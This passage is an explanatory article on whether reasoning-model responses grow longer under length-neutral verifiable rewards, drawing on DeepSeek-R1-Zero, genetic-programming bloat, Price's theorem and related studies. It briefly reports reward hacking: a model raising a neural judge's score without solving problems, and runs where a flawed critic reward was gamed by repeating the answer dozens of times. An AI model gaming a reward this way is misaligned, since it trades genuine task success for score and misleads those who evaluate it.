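# Does reasoning-model output grow when verifiable rewards ignore length?

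## The question and the terms it needs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with known answers, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts often grow longer during training, although the score depends on the final answer, not on the length of the text before it. Researchers disagree about how much of this growth is useful work and how much is a by-product of the training method.

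### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers commonly show a base model worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might narrow what the model would try. The only structure it imposed on the output was a prompt template that required the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another.

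The reward had two equally weighted parts, each a *verifiable reward*, meaning a score computed by a fixed rule. For mathematics problems, the accuracy part was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases checked the code. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because, in its experience, a model in a long training run learns to raise such a judge's score without solving the problem.

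Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average length of responses to the training problems also rose steadily, until the model was using hundreds to thousands of tokens to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this growth to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", though the length curve also jumps at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length. The version published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), includes the same curve and a similar interpretation. Both versions describe a sudden rise in the word "wait" where the model goes back over its own steps, and both connect the longer responses with checking and trying alternative methods.

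Computer scientists had seen something similar decades earlier in *genetic programming*, a form of search that evolves computer programs of variable size by selection, recombination and mutation. *Bloat* is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness, the score used to select programs. It occurs even when the fitness score ignores size, and researchers have proposed several rival theories to explain it.

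R1-Zero's training resembles bloat in that the reward ignored length and the responses grew longer. This does not establish bloat, because accuracy rose about fivefold over the same run and some of the extra text may well have helped. It is hard to judge how much helped from the published curves, since the length curve covers the training problems and the accuracy curve covers AIME. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt the value of the extra text. It reports that, when R1-Zero was run on a separate set of mathematics questions, responses containing self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

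### How a response gets its length

A language model produces text one token at a time. Given the problem and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program draws one, appends it and repeats. The response ends when the program draws the *end token*, which is one entry in the vocabulary, or when the response reaches the *length cap*, the maximum number of tokens the developers allow. A complete response sampled during training is a *rollout*.

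The length of a rollout depends on the probability of the end token at each step. If that probability were a constant one in a thousand, responses would average a thousand tokens, and halving it would double the average. In practice, the probability is close to zero mid-sentence and high after a final answer, so length depends a good deal on whether the model stops after reaching an answer or begins another check.

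Reinforcement learning alters these probabilities through the *policy gradient*. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for a rollout of $|y|$ tokens (the last of them normally the end token) and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The direction in which training moves the parameters is then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

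where $J$ is the expected reward and $A$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which the rollout scored above a baseline. In words: take every token of the rollout, make it more probable if the rollout did better than the baseline and less probable if it did worse.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, uses the mean score of all attempts in the same group as its baseline. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The mean accuracy score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before GRPO rescales them. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and that problem contributes nothing to the step.

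The end token is one of the tokens in the sum. A successful rollout of 3,000 tokens makes stopping at token 3,000 more likely, and makes continuing more likely at each of the 2,999 earlier positions. A successful rollout of 300 tokens does the same for stopping at token 300 and continuing before it. A long rollout contributes more terms than a short one, but those terms add up to the derivative of the log-probability of the whole response. The expected step follows expected reward, and the formula has no separate term for length.

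### Neutral reward and neutral update

A *length-neutral reward* gives two equally correct responses the same score regardless of their lengths. R1-Zero's accuracy reward fits that definition. Its format reward nearly does, but a response that runs on without ever closing its reasoning tag can't receive it.

A *length-neutral update* is a training step whose loss adds no preference for short or long responses beyond what the reward implies. The formula above describes one. Implementations often depart from it, and training can then favour some lengths even when the reward is neutral. Liu and colleagues identify one such departure in GRPO, which, as they write it, divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong rollouts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token carries a penalty of 0.001 in the first and only 0.00025 in the second. Training therefore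 discourages the long failure less per token, even though the verifier gave both the same score. Among correct rollouts, the same division favours short ones.

Training can also discourage longer responses. Many set-ups penalise the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, usually applies this penalty at every token, so a longer response can accumulate a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may implicitly penalise length and keep responses from growing. The penalty is technically part of the reward in PPO, but the verifier's own score stays neutral to length, so it makes more sense to treat the penalty as a feature of the update.

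Response length can change even when neither the reward nor the update favors any particular length. Most obviously, if longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often than shorter ones, rewarding success will lengthen responses, and that growth is not bloat. A length cap has the opposite effect, because a response that it cuts off usually has no final answer and is scored as wrong. A tight cap therefore discourages long attempts, and loosening it removes some of that pressure.

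The starting distribution also matters, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that R1-Zero's training amplified an existing habit. If a model starts out verbose, its responses may get shorter instead. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model, whose answers averaged 950 tokens, to imitate 45,000 long worked solutions. Its answers then averaged 8,719 tokens, and almost half of them reached the test's 12,288-token limit. Several hundred steps of PPO with a verifiable reward, under training caps of 8,192 and later 5,120 tokens, brought the average down to 3,793 while accuracy rose. Because the starting point and the caps both changed, the experiment can't show how much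 each contributed to the fall, but it does show that verifiable rewards don't always make responses longer.

Lastly, behavior can carry over between problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rechecking that increases reward on hard problems may also appear on easy ones, where it adds no reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished R1 model, a successor to R1-Zero with further stages of training, still reasons excessively on simpler questions. Carry-over could explain this, but so could other causes.

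### When the evaluator is not neutral

This differs from the case where the evaluator itself tends to give longer answers higher scores. That was usual a few years ago, when developers mainly used reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful in conversation. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains against the reward model's score.

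Output length had long been known to rise under this procedure, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *A Long Way to Go*. They applied PPO to 7-billion-parameter models in three settings: long-form question answering with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels from upvotes (Stack), and conversation with synthetic preferences (RLCD). Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They then sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward improved within each bin, where length could not account for the gain. This within-bin improvement made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the original answers were already near the length limit.

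The researchers also dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary PPO, and 64% of the time on RLCD, against 63%. The paper concedes that the judges may themselves have favored longer answers. But the length-only training must have changed more than length, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did much worse on both datasets. The growth in length fairly clearly came from the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72 within a batch. None of the team's changes to PPO brought length back to where it had started.

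Li and colleagues come close to a dose-response experiment on the same point, this time on mathematics. A *critic* is a network that estimates, from the text so far, the chance that a response will turn out correct. They trained one against a verifier, froze it, and used its score as the only reward for further training. The score had a flaw. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (a correlation of −0.43). The researchers could subtract a correction for length in varying amounts, and they measured its strength as the spread of the correction within a group of eight responses, relative to the gap in score between right and wrong ones. Four runs used the corrected score directly as the reward:

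| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in mean length | AIME 2026 accuracy, peak | AIME 2026 accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The model began each run at about 21% on this test. Li and colleagues interpret the table as showing that training pushes length in whichever direction still raises the score. The runs with more correction also lasted longer, so the sizes of the changes are not strictly comparable, but longer training alone would not turn shrinkage into growth. The last figure is probably an underestimate, because 97% of rollouts were hitting the 5,120-token cap by the end of that run and length had almost no room left to rise. Much of the added text was repetition of the answer, as the number of times a response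 stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 68.

Two comparisons from the same experiments bear more directly on neutral rewards. When the researchers turned the corrected score into a plain 0 or 1, so that a higher score above the threshold earned nothing extra, mean length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. Under ordinary PPO with the verifier's own reward, mean length stayed flat for 300 steps, while the share of training problems solved rose from 52.2% to 55.8%. Both comparisons used one small model that was well trained before they began, and more than a quarter of its rollouts hit the cap. A model fresh from pre-training and with room to grow might behave differently, as R1-Zero did.

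R1-Zero's reward did not favour long answers, so the growth in its responses needs another explanation. The length curve alone cannot show whether this growth resembles bloat in genetic programming. If accuracy rises too, the longer responses may be needed to solve harder problems, but growth without rising accuracy would look much more like bloat. The question is therefore whether mean response length rises when both the reward and the update are length-neutral, and whether it keeps rising after accuracy has stalled.

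## Why genetic programs grow when fitness ignores size

Genetic programming is a useful comparison because researchers can count every instruction in an evolved program, find out which ones have any effect, turn selection off, and let the search run for thousands of generations after it has stopped improving.

### One generation

An evolved program is usually a tree. Its leaves are inputs or constants, and each inner node is a function that combines the branches below it. A tree for $x\times(x+1)$ has a multiplication at the top, with $x$ on one branch and an addition on the other. A tree's size is the number of nodes, in this case five, and its depth is the number of levels.

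*Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* describes one simple experiment in which Langdon searched for a formula that reproduces $x^4-x^2$ at ten values of $x$ between −1 and 1. The formulas could use $x$, 250 random constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication and a form of division that is defined even when the divisor is zero. The search began with 50 random trees, each representing a formula. A tree's fitness was its average error over the ten points, so trees with the same error had the same fitness regardless of size.

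The algorithm chooses each parent by *tournament*, drawing seven trees at random and keeping the best. *Subtree crossover* then combines two parents. It copies the first parent, picks a random node, and replaces everything from that node down with a copy of a random subtree from the second parent. In Langdon's runs, crossover produced nine-tenths of the children, and there was no mutation. Once there were 50 children, they replaced the old population and the cycle began again.

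Crossover doesn't favour larger trees either. Some children gain nodes and others lose them, and over many random pairings the gains and losses cancel out. Even so, nine of the ten runs bloated, and three hit a ceiling of a million nodes before generation 600, although an 11-node tree can compute $x^4-x^2$ exactly. In the tenth run, the population got stuck early on a three-node tree, and by generation 35 about 90% of the trees were copies of it.

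### Growth depends on selection

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, tested whether selection can make programs grow even when neither the score nor crossover favours size. They used a standard problem, the artificial ant. The ant lives on a 32-by-32 grid, with 89 pieces of food along a twisting trail that has gaps. Its program can move it forward, turn it left or right, check for food ahead, and run two or three branches in sequence. Fitness is the amount of food the ant eats in a limited time.

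Langdon and Poli compared runs in which fitness determined the parents with runs in which it did not, and concluded that selection on fitness caused the growth. Walter Tackett found the same by varying the strength of selection, according to *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008), a doctoral thesis that reviews the competing theories. His programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when he ignored fitness.

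Even with selection switched off, average program size still changes. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, found that it rises and falls in what looks like a random walk. If every tree in the population shrinks to a single node, crossover can only swap one single node for another, so the trees can never grow again. Langdon compares this to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who keeps making fair bets eventually loses everything and has to stop.

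### Long programs outnumber short ones

Langdon and Poli explained the effect of selection by counting programs. Their argument starts from a result in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces* (1997), where they listed or randomly sampled programs for several logical functions. Above some minimum size, the share of programs at each level of performance was roughly the same at every length, so a longer program was no more likely to be good or bad than a shorter one.

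A toy computer from a tutorial by Langdon shows why this might happen. The computer has two one-bit registers and eight instructions, each of which applies a logical operation to the registers and overwrites one of them. When it runs randomly chosen instructions, the probabilities of the registers' four possible states after each instruction depend only on the probabilities just before it. From any starting state, these probabilities approach one quarter each, and each instruction at least halves their remaining distance from one quarter. After ten instructions, that distance is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so adding more instructions barely changes the distribution of the program's outputs.

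The tutorial extends this result from outputs to whole functions, and so to fitness. But the program length at which the distribution settles depends heavily on the type of computer and the size of its memory, and for some machines it is exponentially long. The argument therefore applies only to programs well above this threshold for their problem, and the threshold can be anywhere from short to impossibly long.

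The number of possible programs rises exponentially with size. In the 6-multiplexer, a standard problem, a program must use two address bits to select one of four data bits. If programs are trees built from four logical functions and six inputs, adding one function and one input to a large tree multiplies the number of possible trees by nearly 96. If the share of trees with a given fitness stays constant, the number with that fitness also rises nearly 96-fold.

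Suppose the search has found a good program and can't easily improve on it. Most new programs are worse or about as good. Selection discards the worse ones, and the search moves among programs of equal fitness. Nearly all of those are long, so a search with no bias towards short programs should tend to find longer ones.

The ant problem gives a rough test of the assumption of a constant share. According to Langdon's tutorial, random search needed about 400,000 program evaluations to solve the problem with programs of size 18, 2.7 million at size 50, and 4.7 million at size 500. Solutions therefore became only about twelve times rarer between sizes 18 and 500, while the total number of programs grew by a far larger factor. Langdon and Poli (1998) report that the density of *neutral networks*, which link programs of the same fitness, rises about linearly with program length. A longer program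 thus has more ways to change without affecting its fitness.

This argument does not depend on crossover, or even on trees. Accordingly, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, suggest that bloat is inherent in any search over variable-length representations if the search itself is unbiased. Langdon and Banzhaf (2000), in *Genetic Programming Bloat without Semantics*, tested the idea on six artificial problems in which fitness depended on how a tree was written, not on what it computed. They concluded that a random walk towards the more numerous programs remained a viable explanation.

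Still, the large number of long programs can't be the whole explanation, because something has to move the search toward them. When selection is off, every program is equally likely to reproduce and long programs are just as numerous as before, yet the programs in the population do not grow steadily. A real search changes the programs it already has rather than drawing at random from all possible programs. If those changes are equally likely to add and remove material, the search may never reach the region where most programs lie. On the ant problem, methods that kept only one program at a time and used a length-neutral mutation did not bloat, although a population with the same mutation did.

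### Price's theorem

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published a formula in 1970 that separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes between parent and child. Let $s_i$ be the size of program $i$, $z_i$ the number of children it has, and $\delta_i$ the average difference in size between those children and their parent. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

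$$\Delta\bar s=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,s)}{\bar z}+\frac{\overline{z\,\delta}}{\bar z}$$

The covariance term is positive when larger programs have more children. The other term, the *transmission* term, is positive when children tend to be larger than their parents. If crossover and mutation have no size bias, the transmission term averages zero, and the expected change in mean size equals the covariance term.

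If four programs of sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 have 0, 1, 1 and 2 children respectively, their mean size is 25 and their mean number of children is 1. The covariance between size and number of children is 7.5, so the next generation should have a mean size of 32.5, even though no program tends to produce children larger than itself.

Under tournament selection the number of children depends on rank. Langdon and Poli therefore used an approximation for large populations,

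$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\bar s]\approx\frac{t}{\bar z}\operatorname{Cov}\left(\left(\frac{r}{p}\right)^{t-1},\,s\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of programs in a tournament, $p$ the size of the population and $r$ a program's rank, with the fittest ranked highest. A larger tournament concentrates reproduction among the fittest programs.

Langdon's tutorial compares this kind of prediction with the average of 50 runs on another formula-finding problem, the sextic polynomial. It plots the covariance of size and fitness in each generation against the change in mean size in the next, and concludes that mean size increases only if the covariance is positive. If every program has the same fitness, chance alone decides which ones become parents, so the expected covariance is zero.

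The theorem also applies to other traits, and it can give early warning that a run will fail. In the MAX problem, the goal is to build the tree with the highest value from addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5, within a depth limit. Since $0.5+0.5$ is 1 and $0.5\times0.5$ is 0.25, selection initially removes multiplication. But the best trees need multiplication near the top, where it can combine larger numbers. Langdon measured the covariance between fitness and multiplication in the first few generations and could use it to predict which runs would fail many generations later.

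Price's theorem implies that when crossover and mutation don't change program size on average, a theory of bloat has to explain how size and fitness come to be correlated among the programs actually in the population. The theorem does not explain why larger programs have more children, because it is an identity and would hold just as well if they had fewer.

### Why larger programs might be fitter

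The oldest well-known explanation concerns *introns*, a term from genetics that researchers use for code with no effect on a program's output. For instance, if one input to a logical AND is always 0, the output is always 0, so the subtree on the other input has no effect. If 90% of a tree's nodes lie in such subtrees and crossover cuts the tree at one random point, 90% of cuts leave the program's output unchanged. A child of this tree is therefore more likely to keep its parent's fitness than a child of a tree with less inactive code.

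This matters most when the search has stalled. Few children then improve on their parents, so a program does well merely by having children that are no worse. Large programs with much inactive code have more such children. These children inherit the inactive code, and the process repeats. Langdon traces the idea to Andrew Singleton.

Silva's thesis describes several experiments that count against introns as the full explanation. Sean Luke marked the inactive code in each tree and stopped crossover from cutting there, which removed the code's protective value. The amount of inactive code fell, but the trees kept growing, in some cases more than before. Tackett found that a less destructive form of crossover did not reduce growth either. In support of the intron explanation, Terence Soule and James Foster found that growth fell sharply when they accepted children only if they were strictly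 better than their parents. Luke objected that this rule fills the population with copies of parents and may only delay growth.

Riccardo Poli pointed out that inactive code gives no protection if mutation changes each node with a fixed probability. The risk to the active code then depends only on how much active code there is, because adding inactive code also adds changes. The intron theory therefore depends on an operator that makes a fixed number of changes to each child, regardless of size. Crossover usually does this, and some kinds of mutation can too.

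Soule proposed a further mechanism, *removal bias*, after trying a slightly looser rule that also accepted children as fit as their parents. Trees grew under this rule, though less than with ordinary crossover. He reasoned that inserting a subtree into inactive code is harmless whatever the subtree's size. Removing a subtree is harmless only if it lies wholly within the inactive code, which limits its size. Among children that keep their fitness, gains in size should therefore exceed losses. Soule and Robert Heckendorn found supporting evidence that crossover did more damage when it removed larger branches, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference.

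Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli's theory of *crossover bias* explains growth without relying on inactive code. Crossover moves material between trees without changing their average size, but repeated crossover changes the distribution of sizes. If every program has the same fitness, the population approaches a limiting distribution with many tiny trees, including single nodes, and a few very large ones. When fitness varies, the tiny trees are usually too simple to do well, so selection removes them, which raises the average size. Crossover then produces more tiny trees.

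Silva notes that these explanations do not necessarily contradict one another, and Langdon's 2017 experiments show elements of several. Langdon evolved 500 programs for the 6-multiplexer with crossover alone. In a typical run, he examined 6,695 children that had lost fitness although both their parents had the highest possible score. The damaging crossovers tended to remove more code than they added, as Soule would expect, but this effect was small compared with that of the parents' size. For 90% of these children, the parent that supplied the top of the tree was smaller than average, so small trees were worse at producing undamaged children.

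The protection came mainly from subtrees that gave the same output for every test case even when crossover changed the code below them, rather than from introns in the narrow sense. At generation 400, one typical program had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected its answer. During a later stretch of 500 generations, 99.6% of children had changes only below one of these constant subtrees, and fewer than 0.5% of them lost fitness. About 40% of the children with changes elsewhere lost fitness.

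Langdon also compared the sizes of the evolved trees with the limiting distribution for flat fitness. The distribution roughly predicted the most common size and the numbers of very small and very large trees. But groups of trees had more similar sizes than it predicted, which he took as a sign that even weak selection still had an effect.

These theories apply under different conditions. Crossover bias can occur only when crossover redistributes material between programs. Removal bias requires an operation that replaces one piece of a program with another, as both crossover and subtree mutation do. The intron theory requires the fixed number of changes that Poli identified. The counting argument could apply to any variable-length search, but it is the least specific about what happens from one generation to the next.

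### How fast programs grow

The counting argument can still give a numerical prediction, because long programs are more numerous in some shapes than in others. Most binary trees with $n$ functions have a depth near $2\sqrt{\pi n}$, which lies between the extremes of a near-chain and a perfectly bushy tree. If evolved trees approach this typical shape, a tree of depth $d$ should have about $d^2/(2\pi)$ nodes, counting both functions and leaves.

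Langdon observed that the average depth of program trees grows at a roughly steady rate, often about one level per generation. This implies that size eventually grows with the square of the number of generations. In smaller trees, size rises less steeply with depth, so the exponent should start nearer 1.3 and rise towards 2. The argument does not explain why depth grows steadily, so the prediction rests partly on measurement.

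To test it, he ran the search for $x^4-x^2$ and the 6-multiplexer ten times each, for up to 600 generations. He fitted a power of time to the mean program size from generation 12 onward. An exponent of 1 would mean steady growth, and an exponent of 2 would mean size quadruples whenever time doubles.

| | $x^4-x^2$ | 6-multiplexer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the population | 50 | 500 |
| Average increase in depth per generation | 2.4 levels | 0.6 levels |
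| Exponent, generations 12 to 50 | about 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Exponent over a longer period | 1.9 (to generation 400) | 1.5 (to generation 600) |

A tree that deepens by 2.4 levels per generation would be 960 levels deep after 400 generations and should have about 147,000 nodes. Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In both problems, fitness did not improve in most generations, so Langdon attributed the growth to bloat.

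Growth on the multiplexer problem fell short of the quadratic prediction, and Langdon thinks this was because selection weakened. Fitness there is the number of correct answers out of 64, so programs can easily tie. As the trees grew, crossover became less likely to affect their answers, and in some generations all 500 programs had identical fitness. The share of tournaments in which all seven candidates tied rose towards 100%. Average error on $x^4-x^2$ can take many more values, so small differences in fitness remained. This fits Price's theorem, because the covariance shrinks as fitness becomes uniform. Because its programs tie so easily, the multiplexer is also more similar than $x^4-x^2$ to a task whose reward can only be 0 or 1.

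This growth rate probably does not apply to other kinds of search. Langdon points out that programs bloat differently under different operators and representations, and that earlier work on evolved machine code suggested exponential growth.

In a typical run of his much longer multiplexer experiments, every program had the maximum score by generation 312, but average size kept rising in the long term. Crossover still occasionally produced a worse program. About a third of later generations contained only perfect programs, 28% had a single worse one and 18% had two. One worse program in 500 can affect the outcome of only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments in a generation. But the worse programs tended to be small and never became parents, so their removal was enough to raise average size over thousands of generations.

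Average program size sometimes fell for many generations in a row, too consistently for a simple random walk, and Langdon could not establish why. He also proposed a rough limit to growth. If a program has $S$ nodes and an active core of $c$ nodes, a random cut hits the core with probability $c/S$. With $N$ children in a generation, the expected number of hits is $Nc/S$, which falls below one when $S$ exceeds $Nc$. Damage then becomes rare, so selection has little to remove and size returns to a random walk. For a population of 500 and an average core of 497 nodes, the limit is around 250,000 nodes.

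Most of the runs could not reach that size because they stopped once any single tree reached a million nodes. Langdon therefore ran ten smaller populations of 50 for 100,000 generations without a size limit, and expected growth to level off at around 25,000 nodes. The median of the runs' average tree sizes was 42,507. The largest trees in these runs had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end the average size was at most 6% of the maximum the run had reached. The estimate seems right to within a factor of two for typical size, but it does not predict the peaks.

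### The prediction

These results suggest fairly definite predictions for a search whose score and operators are both neutral in size. Average size should stop rising steadily if parents are chosen without regard to fitness. When fitness determines the choice, size should keep rising after the best score has levelled off, but the growth should slow as scores become equal. An experimenter should be able to delete much of the added material without changing the score. Size should rise towards any limit the experimenter sets. Langdon estimated that one common depth limit would begin to affect a population after about 12 generations, and a test run matched this estimate.

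Growth that fails these tests would need a different explanation, though it isn't necessarily useful. A search without crossover would be especially informative because it would rule out crossover bias, while the counting argument would still give a reason to expect bloat.

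## How selecting correct answers changes average length

A short calculation from the definitions, rather than an experiment, shows how much rewarding correct answers changes average length and in which direction.

### One problem

Suppose a model gives response $y$ to a certain problem with probability $p(y)$. Let $L(y)$ be the length of the response and $R(y)$ its reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The mean reward $\bar R$ is then the model's accuracy on the problem. To select the correct responses, multiply each probability by the reward and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

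$$p'(y)=\frac{p(y)\,R(y)}{\bar R}$$

Wrong responses disappear, and correct ones keep their proportions relative to one another. The new mean length is $\mathbb{E}[LR]/\bar R$, where the expectation uses the old probabilities. Subtracting the old mean $\bar L$ gives

$$\Delta\bar L=\frac{\mathbb{E}[LR]}{\bar R}-\bar L=\frac{\mathbb{E}[LR]-\bar L\,\bar R}{\bar R}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,R)}{\bar R}$$

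This is Price's theorem without the transmission term, because selection passes each response on unchanged.

Suppose that 80% of the responses have 100 tokens and 20% have 1,000, so the mean is 280. If the short ones are correct 40% of the time and the long ones 70%, overall accuracy is 46%. Long responses then make up about 30% of the correct ones, and the mean after selection is about 374 tokens. Other accuracies lead to other results:

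| Accuracy of short responses | Accuracy of long responses | Overall accuracy | Covariance | Mean length after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 46% | +43.2 | 374 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 280 |
| 70% | 40% | 64% | −43.2 | 212.5 |

The reward does not depend on length in any row, but mean length can rise, stay the same or fall. The rise in the first row is larger than the fall in the last because the model in the first row starts with lower accuracy, so selection removes more of its responses.

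Real training steps are gentler than this. If a step makes correct responses $k$ times as likely relative to wrong ones, the same algebra gives

$$\Delta\bar L=\frac{(k-1)\operatorname{Cov}(L,R)}{1+(k-1)\bar R}$$

With $k=2$, the mean in the first row would rise from 280 to about 310 tokens. The mean moves in the same direction for every $k$ above 1, and it approaches the value given by the earlier formula as $k$ grows.

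Both formulas assume that training can change the probability of each response independently, but a language model's responses all depend on the same parameters. Making one long, careful answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely, including some wrong ones. The gap between the reweighted distribution and the trained model's distribution corresponds to Price's transmission term, and it could have either sign.

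The assumption that responses move independently matters most over many steps. If it held, mean length in the first row could never pass 374 tokens, the average among the responses that were initially correct. But suppose training teaches the model to write long answers in general, and its long answers to this problem are still correct 70% of the time. Each round of full selection then multiplies the odds of a long answer by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Mean length rises to 374, 490 and 615 tokens in the first three rounds and eventually approaches 1,000.

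Accuracy rises from 46% towards 70% during that growth, so the added length would not be bloat. Selection can also lengthen responses with almost no gain in accuracy, but only slowly. If 2,000-token answers were correct 70.1% of the time and 1,000-token answers 70%, doubling the odds of a longer answer would take about 485 rounds of full selection.

Selection on length also weakens as the model nears 100% accuracy on a problem. The covariance between length and reward can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. For a reward of 0 or 1, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and about 0.1 at 99%. GRPO offsets part of this decline by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards. At 99% accuracy, however, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts are entirely correct and so contribute nothing. Selection faded similarly in the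 6-multiplexer runs.

### Why correct answers are shorter on average

Correct responses are often shorter than wrong ones, though one might expect the opposite if longer reasoning helps. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) compares four models on MATH500 (500 competition-style mathematics problems), AIME 2024 and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics). Two of the models, the R1-Distill pair, are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The table gives mean length in tokens, with correct responses first and wrong ones second.

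| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Wrong responses were longer than correct ones in all twelve comparisons, from 6% longer for Phi-4 on MMLU-STEM to more than three times as long for both R1-Distill models on MATH500.

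Fatemi and colleagues suggest that long responses may run into dead ends, points from which the model is unlikely to reach the right answer. Examples include endless repetition and a complete detour from the intended reasoning. Writing more can help the model find a solution while the risk of a dead end is low, but mostly gives it more chances to fail when the risk is high. They therefore separate the gains in accuracy from the growth in length, which they attribute to the training loss.

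These averages pool responses to many problems, with only 4 to 16 responses per problem, judging by the sample counts, so they don't establish that selecting correct responses would shorten the average for any one problem. Hard problems tend to get long responses and many wrong ones. Wrong responses could be longer on average even if longer responses were more likely to be correct on every problem. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model answered correctly in 93% of its MATH500 attempts, so its 142 wrong responses probably came mostly from the hardest problems.

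Response length seems to vary considerably with difficulty. Correct responses from the smaller R1-Distill model were about twice as long on AIME as on MATH500. In *LSPO*, Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) treat the average length of a model's responses to a question as a sign of how difficult the question is for the model, and they use it to choose training questions. When they kept only the 60% of questions with the shortest responses, training scores were generally higher, probably because those questions were easier, but average accuracy on three test sets was 37.7%, compared with 37.9% without the filter.

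A made-up example with two problems shows how much pooling can mislead. The model attempts both problems equally often, and half its responses to each are the shorter kind.

| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 200 tokens, 80% correct | 400 tokens, 90% correct |
| Hard problem | 1,000 tokens, 10% correct | 2,000 tokens, 20% correct |

Longer responses are more accurate on both problems. Yet over the two problems together, correct responses average 510 tokens and wrong ones 1,290, because most of the correct responses come from the easy problem. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, separates the two effects:

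$$\operatorname{Cov}(L,R)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{Cov}(L,R\mid x)\right]+\operatorname{Cov}_x\left(\bar L_x,\bar R_x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, and $\bar L_x$ and $\bar R_x$ are the mean length and mean reward on it. The first term on the right is the average *within-problem covariance*, which measures how length and correctness vary together among responses to the same problem. The second term is the covariance of mean length and mean reward across problems. In the example, the within-problem term is +15 and the between-problem term is −210, for a total of −195.

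Only the within-problem term affects what the model learns to write, because the model can't swap a hard problem for an easy one with shorter answers. GRPO's per-problem baseline also keeps a long response from being penalized merely because its problem is hard. Full selection would raise mean length from 300 to 306 tokens on the easy problem and from 1,500 to 1,667 on the hard one, although the pooled averages suggest a decrease.

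### Comparing responses to the same problem

Estimating within-problem covariance requires many responses to each problem. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 per problem from each of two models, grouped each model's responses by length, and measured the accuracy of each group. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, was tested on problems from AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model with extensive training on verifiable rewards, was tested on the harder AIME 2025.

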